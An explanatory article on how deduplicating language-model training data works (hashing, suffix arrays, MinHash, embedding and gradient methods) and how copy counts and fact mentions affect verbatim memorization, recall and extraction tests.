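# How removing duplicate training text affects what language models copy, know and make up

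## Training text, copies and facts: the background

Deduplication is the removal of repeated text from a corpus, the collection of documents on which a developer trains a language model, usually leaving one copy of each text. Text gathered from the web contains the same licence notice, news story or product page many times, and training on the hundredth copy takes as much computation as training on the first. Removing copies also changes how the trained model behaves. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that it cut the share of copied text in a model's output about tenfold. Most developers now deduplicate routinely.

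When a page is repeated, so are the facts on it. If a developer deletes nine of ten identical biographies, the deletion also removes nine statements of the person's birthplace. Whether losing those statements matters depends on how a model learns from text.

### How a model learns from text

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of the phrase "so long and thanks for". The model in the example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, the model picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and predicts again.

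Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are close to whole words. Words in other languages are split into more pieces. For example, the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens. Developers also measure corpora in tokens. According to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Meta's Llama 3 model has a vocabulary of 128,000 distinct tokens and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text.

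The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. It starts from random parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its predictions. At each position in each document, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and takes the negative logarithm. This is the loss. If the text continues with "all" in the example above, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the loss smaller, and moves on. For a corpus of N documents, Zeng and colleagues write the quantity to minimize as

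$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\log \pi(x^i_j \mid x^i_{<j};\theta)$$

where x with indices i and j is token j of document i, the symbol with "<j" stands for all the tokens before it, θ is the set of parameters and π is the probability that the model assigns.

This formula has no term for whether two documents are the same. If a text x appears c(x) times, its loss simply enters the sum c(x) times, so the same objective, taken over distinct texts only, is

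$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{distinct } x} c(x)\,\log \pi(x;\theta)$$

The text's copy count, c(x), acts as a weight. A page with ten copies has ten times the effect on the parameters as a page with one, at least until the model predicts the page well and there is little loss left to remove. Accidental duplication therefore upweights some training examples, making them count more than others, without anyone having chosen them.

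One full pass over the corpus is an epoch. Over E epochs, a text with copy count c comes up c × E times. Lee and colleagues trained their models for about two epochs, so a page with ten copies would have come up about twenty times. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish writing from before 1918, gives as one reason to deduplicate that near-duplicates raise the effective number of epochs for some texts. Developers also repeat text on purpose. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues describe a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. They first removed copies, then repeated the web pages with the best quality scores up to seven times.

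Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, is easier to interpret than the loss itself, and lower is better. An average loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which, as *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) explains, is the perplexity of a model choosing evenly among roughly seven tokens at each step. Developers compute perplexity on test text held back from training, but copies of that text in the training data can make the result misleadingly low. Lee and colleagues found that Transformer-XL, an older model, had a perplexity of 23.6 on test examples with no near-duplicate in its training data and 10.1 on examples that had one, with much of the lower figure due to prior exposure.

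Language models acquire facts as they learn to predict text. To predict the words that follow "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is", a model needs some stored link between the title and Virginia Woolf. Jurafsky and Martin attribute most of what a language model can do to knowledge gained this way in pretraining.

Later training, or fine-tuning, uses far less text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from prompts paired with good answers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that the objective is still to predict the next token, but the dataset is smaller and of higher quality. Developers then often use people's ratings of answers to train a reward model, which scores the language model's output, and adjust the language model to score higher. Most of the text and most of the copies are in the pretraining data.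 Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material before fine-tuning began.

### Why web text holds so many copies

Much of the repetition comes from how developers collect pages. Crawlers, the programs that download web pages, revisit the same sites and archive pages again even if they have not changed. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) extracted text from 786 million web pages, collected in 26 crawls of German university websites between 2012 and 2025. They found only 111 million different texts, 86 percent fewer. Single crawls also contained copies, because the crawler had fetched a page twice or because several addresses served identical text.

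Large public corpora can still contain many copies after deduplication. FineWeb, a widely used corpus, draws on successive snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive. Its makers removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, so copies in different snapshots remain. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports a test on this deduplicated text in which keeping only one document per web address removed 71.5 percent of the remaining tokens. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual successor. Merging the copies across each corpus would have left 58 million.

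Publishers also copy text, as when many sites run the same news agency story with small changes. Lee and colleagues found one report that was identical on two sites except that it opened with a place name on one and with "(AP)" on the other. Whole documents also reappear on mirror sites, under other domains and with a new header or footer, and *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) lists licences and plagiarism as further sources of duplicates. The amount of duplication in a corpus varies widely with its source. Lee and colleagues classed 13.6 percent of the examples in a news corpus as near-duplicates, meaning texts that share most of their wording, but only 0.4 percent in English Wikipedia. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) reports that the same procedure removed 22.4 percent of the documents in an Armenian news corpus but 0.9 percent in a Russian collection from the same crawler, so the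 copying in the Armenian corpus reflects how Armenian outlets publish more than how anyone collected the pages.

Templates also create duplicates, because software generates huge numbers of pages by filling a fixed text with new names, prices and dates. In C4, a corpus of web text, Lee and colleagues found a 61-word passage of advice on wedding design repeated verbatim 61,036 times.

Duplicates from all these causes can make up most of a crawl. Ettinger and colleagues started their deduplication with 38.7 billion web documents, already filtered for quality. Removing exact duplicates left 12.8 billion. Removing near-duplicates and repeated passages then reduced the total to 9.7 billion, a quarter of the starting number.

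Removing duplicate documents leaves some repeated passages, because pages that differ overall may still share a paragraph or a menu. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent, in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, split a document-deduplicated corpus into lines, merging the shortest ones, and counted how often each occurred in the whole corpus. Only 54.2 percent of the text by length was in lines that occurred once. In the samples the team read, the most frequent lines were mostly navigation menus, licence statements and advertisements. Lines with only a few copies were more varied and included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposted articles. Removing repeated cookie notices loses nothing useful, but it is harder to decide whether to remove copies of a paragraph that appears three times, because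 those copies may account for most of the corpus's statements of some fact.

### Copying, recalling and making things up

Verbatim memorization is a model's ability to output a long passage of its training text word for word. Factual recall is answering a question correctly from what the model learned in training, with no document to consult. Confabulation, which most papers call hallucination, is presenting a plausible but false statement as fact. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives its answers match how often those answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct.

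Verbatim memorization and factual recall overlap but are different. *SoK*, a survey of memorization by Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), treats them as separate categories. One common definition in the survey breaks a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "birthplace" and a town, and counts the fact as memorized if the model supplies the object when given the other two. A model that can recite a biography has stored the birthplace it mentions, at least in that wording, but a model can also give the birthplace correctly without being able to recite a single sentence of the source.

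A model can leak private information without copying its training text verbatim. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, imagine a training sentence that gives John Smith's phone number. A model might later write that somebody phoned John Smith yesterday, and include the number. Researchers usually test for verbatim memorization with continuations of about 50 tokens, and such a test would miss this leak.

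A birthplace and a phone number are both values linked to a person, and the training loss rewards a model equally for predicting either. People want models to learn birthplaces but object to them learning phone numbers. Even so, the type of information doesn't always determine whether a model should learn it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that an emergency service's phone number looks just like personal data, yet a model ought to learn it. Lee and colleagues counted all copied text alike, whether it was a phone number, a stock phrase or a quotation from a public figure, so the tenfold drop they found in copying is only a loose measure of harm avoided.

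### Ana, Ben and Chloe

An invented example helps distinguish texts from facts. Suppose a corpus contains pages about three people. Ana's biography appears word for word on ten pages. Ten pages also tell Ben's life, but each has a different author and they share almost no phrasing. Chloe's biography appears on one page. Each page gives the person's birthplace once.

The copy count is how many times a text appears in the corpus. The mention count is how many times the corpus states a fact, in any wording. Ana's biography has a copy count of 10, and each of Ben's ten texts has a copy count of 1. Each person's birthplace has a mention count of 10.

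A developer now deduplicates the text. Removing exact duplicates or near-duplicates leaves one of Ana's pages and all ten of Ben's. If the method works perfectly, removing semantic duplicates, which say the same thing in different words or another language, leaves one page for each person.

| State of the corpus | Ana: copies | Ana: mentions | Ben: copies of each text | Ben: mentions | Chloe: copies | Chloe: mentions |
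|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deduplication | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| After exact or near-duplicate removal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| After semantic removal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If several distinct texts each state a fact once, the fact's mention count is the sum of the texts' copy counts. Exact deduplication sets every copy count to 1, leaving one mention per distinct text, so Ana has one and Ben has ten. Ana's birthplace is now a single-mention fact, one that the training data state exactly once, like Chloe's. Semantic deduplication then merges the distinct texts, which reduces Ben's ten mentions to one even though his copy counts never change.

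In real corpora, duplicate filters can miss copies of the same work or match texts that state different facts. *Wieszcz-XIX* notes that a clean transcription of an old book and a machine-read scan in period spelling share so few tokens that a method based on wording treats them as separate texts. Templates cause the opposite problem. Lee and colleagues show two advertisements with nearly identical wording, one for flights from Halifax to Basel and the other for flights from Kahului to Dubrovnik. If a near-duplicate filter keeps only one of them, the corpus may no longer mention the details of the other route.

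An experiment would have to separate the effect of copies from the effect of mentions. Training one model on a corpus with its copies and another on the same corpus without them changes both Ana's copy count and her mention count, so any difference in what the models output about her could come from either. Comparing Ana with Ben in the original corpus keeps mentions at ten and varies the copies, but the variety of wording also changes. Comparing Ben with Chloe keeps every copy count at one and varies the mentions. Lee and colleagues measured copying and perplexity but did not investigate the possible downsides of deduplication, though they noted that answering questions without a document requires memorization. Their work leaves open which losses come from removing copies and which from removing mentions, and the answer differs for Ana, Ben and Chloe.

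## What counts as a duplicate and how duplicates are found

Exact duplicates match token for token, near-duplicates share most of their wording, and semantic duplicates share only their meaning. A developer applying any of these definitions still has to make decisions.

Whether two texts count as exact duplicates depends on how the developer prepares them. Lee and colleagues show a sentence about a move to California in 1979 that appears once with a comma after the year and once without. A token-for-token comparison treats the two versions as different. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* describes a process that removes punctuation and accents and lowercases the text before comparing, which would make them identical. The unit of comparison also matters, since two different pages can share a paragraph.

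To find near-duplicates, the developer has to choose a measure of shared wording and a cutoff. A sensible cutoff should match the two versions of the news report that opened with "MINEOLA, N.Y." on one site and "(AP)" on another. But Lee and colleagues' procedure also matched two Wikipedia pages about different categories of the same award, because both open with the same headings and boilerplate.

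Semantic duplication comes in degrees. A faithful translation says the same thing as its original, but two of the ten independent biographies of Ben in the earlier example might agree on his birthplace and career while only one of them mentions his children. The definition doesn't settle whether those two are duplicates. In practice, developers compare wording, or numerical summaries of meaning, and hope that texts that are similar by these measures also say similar things.

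### Hashes and Bloom filters

Comparing every pair of documents takes too long. C4, with about 360 million documents, contains about 65 million billion pairs. Developers instead compute a hash of each document, a short number that a fixed function derives from the text. Identical texts always have the same hash, and different texts almost never share one if the hash is long enough. A program can then find exact duplicates by looking for repeated hashes.

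A Bloom filter finds duplicates without storing the hashes. It is a long row of bits, all 0 at the start. For each document, several hash functions each pick a position in the row. If any of those bits is still 0, the document is new, and the program changes them all to 1. If all of them are already 1, the program drops the document as a duplicate. This catches every true copy, but it occasionally drops a unique document because earlier documents have already set all of its bits to 1. With ten bits per document and seven hash functions, this happens to just under 1 percent of new documents once the filter is full. Such a filter for RealNews, a corpus of 31 million news articles, would take up only about 39 megabytes.

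The RealNews team used a Bloom filter but hashed only the first 100 characters of each article, so they missed copies with different openings. Lee and colleagues found a Reuters story from Kuala Lumpur about motorcycles that was in the corpus twice, once opening with the dateline and once with a photo caption. Hashing only the first 100 characters also drops an article that shares nothing but those characters with another.

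Hashing also works on smaller units. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, the OSCAR corpus's developers hashed lines and CC-100's developers hashed paragraphs. For the web portion of the Dolma corpus, the developers applied a Bloom filter to web addresses, documents and paragraphs.

### Suffix arrays

A repeated passage can start anywhere in a document. To find such passages, Lee and colleagues joined the whole corpus into one long sequence and built a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the sequence, and the array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in alphabetical order. Their example is the word "banana":

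| Suffix, in alphabetical order | Starting position |
|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| ana | 4 |
| anana | 2 |
| banana | 1 |
| na | 5 |
| nana | 3 |

The array is the right-hand column, 6 4 2 1 5 3. Sorting places suffixes that begin alike next to each other. Here "ana" and "anana" are neighbours and share their first three letters, so the string "ana" occurs twice in the word, at positions 4 and 2. A program can find all repeats by going down the list once and comparing each suffix with the next.

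In a real corpus the program looks for neighbours that share at least 50 tokens. Lee and colleagues chose this threshold after plotting how often sequences of each length recur. Matches shorter than 10 tokens are very common because ordinary phrases recur, and the curve bends at about that length. The team read matches of 25 tokens, found no false positives, and doubled the length for safety. On one machine with 96 processor cores, building the 1.5-terabyte array for C4 took less than 12 hours, and deduplication took less than another hour.

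Suffix arrays catch the report with two datelines, because everything after the opening matches. They miss translations and pairs of template pages that differ in a name or number every 30 tokens.

### MinHash

MinHash compares whole documents and tolerates small differences. *SEDD* (2025), which describes a faster implementation for graphics processors, calls it a standard approach to finding approximate duplicates. It starts from the set of 5-grams in each document, which are all the runs of five consecutive words. The Jaccard index of two sets is the number of 5-grams in both, divided by the number in at least one:

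$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

In the report with two datelines, if m words follow the dash after "MINEOLA, N.Y." in one version and after "(AP)" in the other, the versions share m − 3 of their m distinct 5-grams. This counts the dash as a word and assumes that no 5-gram occurs twice in the report. The index is therefore 1 − 3/m, which is 0.985 for a report of 200 words but only 0.7 for a sentence of ten words, so the same change of dateline lowers the index much more in a short text.

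The index is sensitive to editing because each changed word alters five 5-grams. If someone copies a long article and replaces one word in every 45, the index falls to 0.8. Replacing one word in every 15 lowers it to 0.5. Ben's ten biographies, which share almost no phrasing, would have an index near zero.

Computing this index for all pairs would again take too long, so the program replaces each set of 5-grams with a short signature. It applies a hash function to every 5-gram in a document and keeps only the smallest value. A good hash function in effect puts the 5-grams in random order, so every 5-gram that occurs in either of two documents has the same chance of producing the smallest value. The two documents' minima agree if the 5-gram with the smallest value occurs in both, which happens with probability J. The program repeats this with other hash functions and stores the list of minima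 as the document's signature.

It then splits the list into r buckets of b minima each, and matches two documents if they agree on every value in at least one bucket. Sorting the buckets is enough to find these agreements, without comparing documents pair by pair. If s is the similarity of two documents, all b values in a given bucket agree with probability s^b. The probability that this fails in all r buckets is (1 − s^b)^r, so the documents match with probability

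$$P = 1-(1-s^b)^r$$

Lee and colleagues used b = 20 and r = 450, which takes 9,000 hash functions. For a pair with similarity 0.8, s^b is about 0.0115. The chance that none of the 450 buckets agrees is 0.9885 to the power of 450, or about 0.005, so the program matches the pair 99.5 percent of the time. For a pair with similarity 0.7, s^b is 0.0008 and the chance of a match falls to 30 percent. *The FineWeb Datasets* used 14 buckets of 8, or 112 hash functions. The table applies the formula to both settings. Its second column assumes a long text with evenly spaced replacements.

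| Similarity s | One word replaced in every | Match with b = 20, r = 450 | Match with b = 8, r = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 0.04% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 20 | 1.6% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 28 | 30% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 35 | 76% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 45 | 99.5% | 92% |
| 0.85 | 62 | almost 100% | 98.8% |

Both settings match about three quarters of pairs with a similarity of 0.75. Using more hashes makes the cutoff sharper but requires computing, storing and comparing more values. The FineWeb team judged that the compute and storage saved by using fewer hashes made up for the uncertainty near the threshold.

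Other teams have set different thresholds. Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*, chose 40 buckets of 20 to match pages with a similarity of 0.9, and used runs of five characters instead of words. They give the probability of a match at 0.9 as 92.5 percent, though the formula yields 99.4 percent. At a similarity of 0.8, their setting matches only 37 percent of pairs, while the other two settings would match most of them. Two corpora described as free of near-duplicates may therefore still differ in how much lightly reworded text they contain.

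Some teams check the pairs matched in the buckets before treating them as duplicates. Lee and colleagues first rejected pairs whose true Jaccard index was 0.8 or lower, then those whose edit similarity was 0.8 or lower. To calculate edit similarity, they divided the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracted the result from 1. The RefinedWeb team used the same buckets but skipped both checks, because they had plenty of data and mainly wanted to avoid missing duplicates. A pair with a Jaccard index of 0.7 therefore always survives Lee and colleagues' procedure, but has a 30 percent chance of losing a page under RefinedWeb's.

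Developers then group the matched documents into clusters. If A matches C and B matches C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. Similarity can weaken along such chains. If each link has a similarity of 0.8, the documents at the ends of a two-link chain are only guaranteed a similarity of at least 0.6, and those at the ends of a three-link chain at least 0.4. Developers usually keep one document per cluster, so they can delete a page that is rather different from the one they keep.

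A text and its translation share almost no 5-grams, so MinHash will not match them at any choice of b and r. Some developers never compare texts across languages. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) extended the FineWeb procedure to more than 1,000 languages and ran MinHash on each language separately.

### How much duplication Lee and colleagues found

Lee and colleagues applied both suffix arrays and MinHash to C4, RealNews, LM1B and Wiki-40B. LM1B contains 30 million single sentences of news commentary, and they used the English Wikipedia part of Wiki-40B.

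| Corpus | Training examples with a near-duplicate in the training set | Training tokens in exact repeats of 50 tokens or more | Validation examples with a near-duplicate in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% | 4.60% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% | 14.35% |
| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% | 4.92% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 2.76% | 0.67%–0.72% |

The range in the last cell covers two measures. In Wiki-40B, 0.72 percent of validation examples have a near-duplicate in the training set, and 0.67 percent of validation tokens are in passages that exactly repeat training text.

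Of the first two columns of figures, one counts examples and the other counts tokens. LM1B has few long repeats because 90 percent of its sentences are shorter than 50 tokens, and the suffix array would miss those even if they were identical. In C4, 77 percent of the examples that MinHash removed also contained an exact repeat of at least 50 tokens. Only the comparison of whole documents found the other 23 percent.

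Most clusters in C4 were small. About 1.8 million were single pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 pages each, and the largest had 250,933. The wedding passage with 61,036 copies was also in C4. C4 and RealNews had already been deduplicated with simple hashing, so these figures count only the duplicates it missed. They don't include paraphrases or translations, which neither method can detect.

### Comparing meanings with embeddings

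Developers use embeddings to find texts that mean the same thing but are worded differently. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text. Texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, introduced the best-known method. Documentation from the chip maker NVIDIA sets it out in five steps:

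1. Compute an embedding for each document.
2. Sort the embeddings into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of all pairs within each cluster.
4. Treat pairs above a chosen threshold as duplicates.
5. Keep one document from each group of duplicates.

Comparing documents only within clusters makes the search practical. If 100 million documents are split into 10,000 equal clusters, the number of comparisons falls by a factor of 10,000. However, the program misses duplicates that land in different clusters.

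Abbas and colleagues define semantic duplicates as pairs that are "semantically similar, but not exactly identical", so two items can count as duplicates without saying the same thing. In a test on part of LAION, a collection of captioned images, *SemDeDup* removed half of the data with minimal loss of performance. This is good evidence that much of LAION was redundant for the tasks tested, but it doesn't show that each deleted item had an equivalent among those that remained.

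Much of what embeddings catch in web text is repetitive wording that MinHash missed. In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) embedded web pages with a small language model and inspected the densest clusters. They found, for example, advertisements for Nike shoes that software had generated from a single template. Clusters of templated or highly redundant text remained even after MinHash. *CuraWeb* (2026), which also runs an embedding step after comparing n-grams, reports clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of documents, in which as many as 99.96 percent of the documents were duplicates.

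Choosing a threshold is difficult here too. *CuraWeb* reports that existing methods typically use a fixed cosine cutoff, such as 0.95, and found that this deleted too much near the boundary. It instead uses a weighted vote for pairs between 0.90 and 1.00, which preserved more technical documents. An embedding compresses a whole page into one list of numbers, so a single changed fact may barely change it. How close a translation is to its original depends on the embedding model, and a model trained mostly on English may place them far apart.

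### What removal does to the text

After MinHash or an embedding comparison, developers usually keep one document from each cluster of duplicates and drop the rest. The FineWeb team kept a random one, while Okazaki and colleagues kept the most recently crawled. Penedo and colleagues also recorded the size of each cluster, so the number of copies remained available after the extras were removed.

For a repeated passage inside a longer document, there are more options. The team behind *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* compared four:

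- **Cut the passage.** The rest of the document stays, but the cut may fall in the middle of a sentence.
- **Mask its loss.** The passage stays in the document as context, but the training program ignores the loss on its tokens. The model can use the passage to predict what follows, and gets no training in producing the passage itself. The computation spent on those tokens is partly wasted.
- **Drop the document if more than 20 percent of it is duplicated.** Long documents may then keep sizeable repeated passages.
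- **Drop any document with a duplicated passage.** This can delete a long original article because of one shared notice.

The team found no significant differences in how the trained models performed on tasks they had not been specifically trained for, and chose to remove the duplicates. The benchmarks cover abilities such as sentence completion and common-sense reasoning, and the average score would barely change if a model lost a few rare facts.

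How many copies the developer cuts matters more for such facts. When two documents share a passage, Lee and colleagues describe removing it from one of them, while the RefinedWeb team removed every copy. Suppose Ana's biography is a long paragraph on ten otherwise different pages. Cutting nine copies leaves one mention of her birthplace, but cutting all ten leaves none.

Cutting repeated passages out of documents can also separate a claim from its source. Lee and colleagues point out that attributions often recur across documents. If a program removes only the repeated attribution, the model may learn the content but not where it came from.

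### Duplicates that depend on the model

All the methods so far compare texts without regard to the model that will train on them. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, argue that the model matters, because two texts that are different for a weak model can be redundant for a strong one.

Their measure is the gradient of the loss on a document, which determines how a training step on that document changes the parameters. If the gradients of two documents point in the same direction, training on either one pushes the model the same way. For a model with parameters θ, Kazdan and colleagues call documents x and x′ effective duplicates if

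$$\mathrm{sim}_\theta(x,x') \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of the two gradients and ε is a chosen tolerance between 0 and 1. Since the gradients depend on θ, the same pair can meet the condition for one model and fail it for another.

To test the idea, the team took 1,000 educational web texts and made several altered versions of each by translating it into Chinese, French or German, deleting about 5 percent of its words, replacing about 5 percent of its characters, or capitalizing every other letter. They then compared the gradient of each altered text with that of its original, using pairs of unrelated English texts as a baseline. In weaker models, the gradients mostly reflected surface features such as language and capitalization, so several kinds of altered text were no closer to their originals than unrelated texts were to each other. In more capable models,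 altered texts were consistently closer to their originals than the baseline pairs were. This gap grew during training, and larger models reached a gap of a given size in fewer steps.

This is convincing evidence that capable models respond to shared meaning across languages. It is weaker evidence that semantic duplicates affect the training of these models much as exact duplicates do, because a translation can be much more similar to its original than an unrelated text is and still have a similarity well below 1 − ε for a small ε.

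A second experiment, by Kazdan and colleagues, tested how the size of a corpus affects the similarity of its documents. They computed embeddings for 192 million documents from a corpus that had already been deduplicated, drew samples of between 10,000 and 100 million documents, and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour in the sample. Neighbours naturally get closer as a sample grows, and at first they did so along a predictable curve. In samples of more than about 10 million documents, close neighbours multiplied much faster than the curve predicted. In a corpus of machine-written text, this began at about a tenth of that size.

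Leftover near-duplicates could produce the same pattern. If a document has exactly one close copy among the 192 million, a sample of 1 million that includes the document has a 0.5 percent chance of also including the copy, while a sample of 100 million has a 52 percent chance. *The FineWeb Datasets* describes a similar effect in a simulation where every document had 100 copies, yet almost every document in a small enough sample was unique. The embedding results therefore show that large corpora hold more close neighbours than small samples suggest, but not how many of them are paraphrases or translations.

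Kazdan and colleagues also derive a formula for how much independent training signal a corpus provides. Let n be the number of documents in training. Let ρ be the expected gradient similarity, after subtracting the average gradient, of two different texts with the same meaning. Let K_eff be the effective number of distinct meanings, which is 1 divided by the probability that two randomly drawn documents share a meaning. The effective sample size is then

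$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K_{\mathrm{eff}}}$$

If a model trains on 10 million documents that express 1 million equally common meanings, the effective sample size is about 5 million when ρ is 0.1 and about 1 million when ρ is 0.9. The more capable model, which has the higher ρ, gets less new signal from the same corpus.

The formula reduces a corpus to very few numbers, and a single large cluster can dominate K_eff. If all 250,933 pages in C4's largest cluster were treated as having the same meaning, that cluster alone would keep K_eff below about 2.1 million, however varied the other 360 million documents were. Extra documents can still teach a model something when the effective sample size is small. Ten biographies of Ben that move the parameters in similar directions provide less independent signal than ten unrelated pages, but repeated updates in one direction may be what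 a model needs to learn his birthplace.

Finally, the team trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Limited pools did little harm to the smallest models, but as computation grew, the loss rose further above that of models trained on almost entirely fresh text. These runs used exact repeats in place of semantic duplicates, a substitution that Kazdan and colleagues describe as a pessimistic worst case. An exact repeat has the same gradient as its original in a model of any size, so growing sensitivity to meaning cannot explain the growing penalty. One likely cause is that the larger models trained on more documents and so went through the same pool more often. Testing paraphrases and translations directly would require training much larger models, and the team lacked the computing power.

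## How the number of copies affects verbatim memorization

Each extra copy of a text adds to its weight in training, so a model should predict the text better when the training data contains many copies than when it contains one. It is harder to establish whether the model will also write the text out word for word, because researchers test for copying in different ways.

### Three tests that can disagree

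In the simplest test, researchers let the model generate text without a prompt and search the training data for matches. Lee and colleagues counted a generated token as copied if it belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens that occurs in the training data. This test measures how often a model copies without being prompted to, but it misses passages that the model would recite only if given the right opening.

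*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses a continuation test for memorization. It calls a string extractable with k tokens of context if the string directly follows some k-token prefix in the training data and the model outputs it when given that prefix under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding means picking the most likely token at every step. In the paper's example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable with four words of context if the model continues "My phone number is" with those digits. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) lists this test under "discoverable" memorization and uses "extractable" for text that at least one prompt can make the model output.

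Tests based on loss don't require the model to write anything. They check whether training on a text made the model better at predicting it. The strictest version is counterfactual memorization, which *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates as

$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S'\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S'),x)\big]$$

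where S and S′ are random subsets of the training data that do and do not contain the text x, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M is the accuracy of that model on x. Carlini and colleagues rejected this definition for large models because it takes hundreds or thousands of training runs. A cheaper substitute compares the loss on texts that were in the training data with the loss on similar texts that were not. Membership inference, judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data, relies on the same difference.

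Memorization usually shows up in the loss at lower copy counts than in continuation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages into training corpora a known number of times. For Wikipedia passages in a model with 8 billion parameters, the loss was measurably lower at 4 copies, but exact continuation became more common only at 16. A model can learn most of a passage before it can reproduce it exactly, because exact continuation requires every token to be right. If the correct token has a 95 percent chance of ranking first at each position, independently of the others, greedy decoding gets all 50 tokens of a passage right only 8 percent of the time. At 99 percent per position, it succeeds 61 percent of the time.

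A successful extraction shows that the text was in the training data, but a failed one doesn't show that it was absent, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) gives cases where a model provably retains statistical traces of its data although nobody could extract the data from it. According to *TRAP* (2026), all these tests compare the model's probability for some tokens with a reference value, and extraction also depends on the prompt, the decoding method and the number of samples.

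Continuation tests can also overcount memorized text. A model can continue a list of consecutive numbers without having seen that list, and *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a fixed threshold for recall will count such text as memorized. Results can also change when a test is repeated. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) sampled sequences from a published list of memorized text and could not reproduce 10 to 20 percent of them with the same models. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, probably because of tiny numerical differences between machines.

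### One corpus, deduplicated two ways

Lee and colleagues ran the experiment that made deduplication standard advice. They trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models: one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. Each model then generated 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens with no prompt. The table gives the share of generated tokens that were copied.

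| Training text | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Exact repeats removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

The often-quoted tenfold reduction describes the models after one epoch, when the factors were 10 and 14. After two epochs, they were 6 and 9. The rise in the two lower rows is expected, because the models saw every remaining text a second time, but extra exposure can't explain why the model trained on the original corpus copied less after the second epoch. The team trained only one large model per corpus, so it is unclear how much these rates would vary from run to run, though a difference of six times or more is unlikely to be chance.

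They also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of various documents. For training documents that had duplicates, the model trained on the original corpus reproduced the true continuation more than 40 percent of the time. A continuation counted as reproduced if its edit similarity to the true one was above 0.8, which is a looser standard than in the unprompted test. Both models trained on deduplicated data did this far less, though they still copied more from documents that had duplicates in the original corpus than from unique ones.

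Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting ordinary text. On C4 validation pages with no near-duplicates in the corpus, all the models had about the same perplexity. On validation pages with near-duplicates in the training set, the deduplicated models had clearly higher perplexity because they had seen fewer copies of those pages. On text from outside C4, removing duplicates helped slightly, if anything. The large model trained without exact repeats had a perplexity almost 3 points lower on Wikipedia than the one trained on the original corpus, while smaller models that differed only in their random starting point varied by about 1 point.

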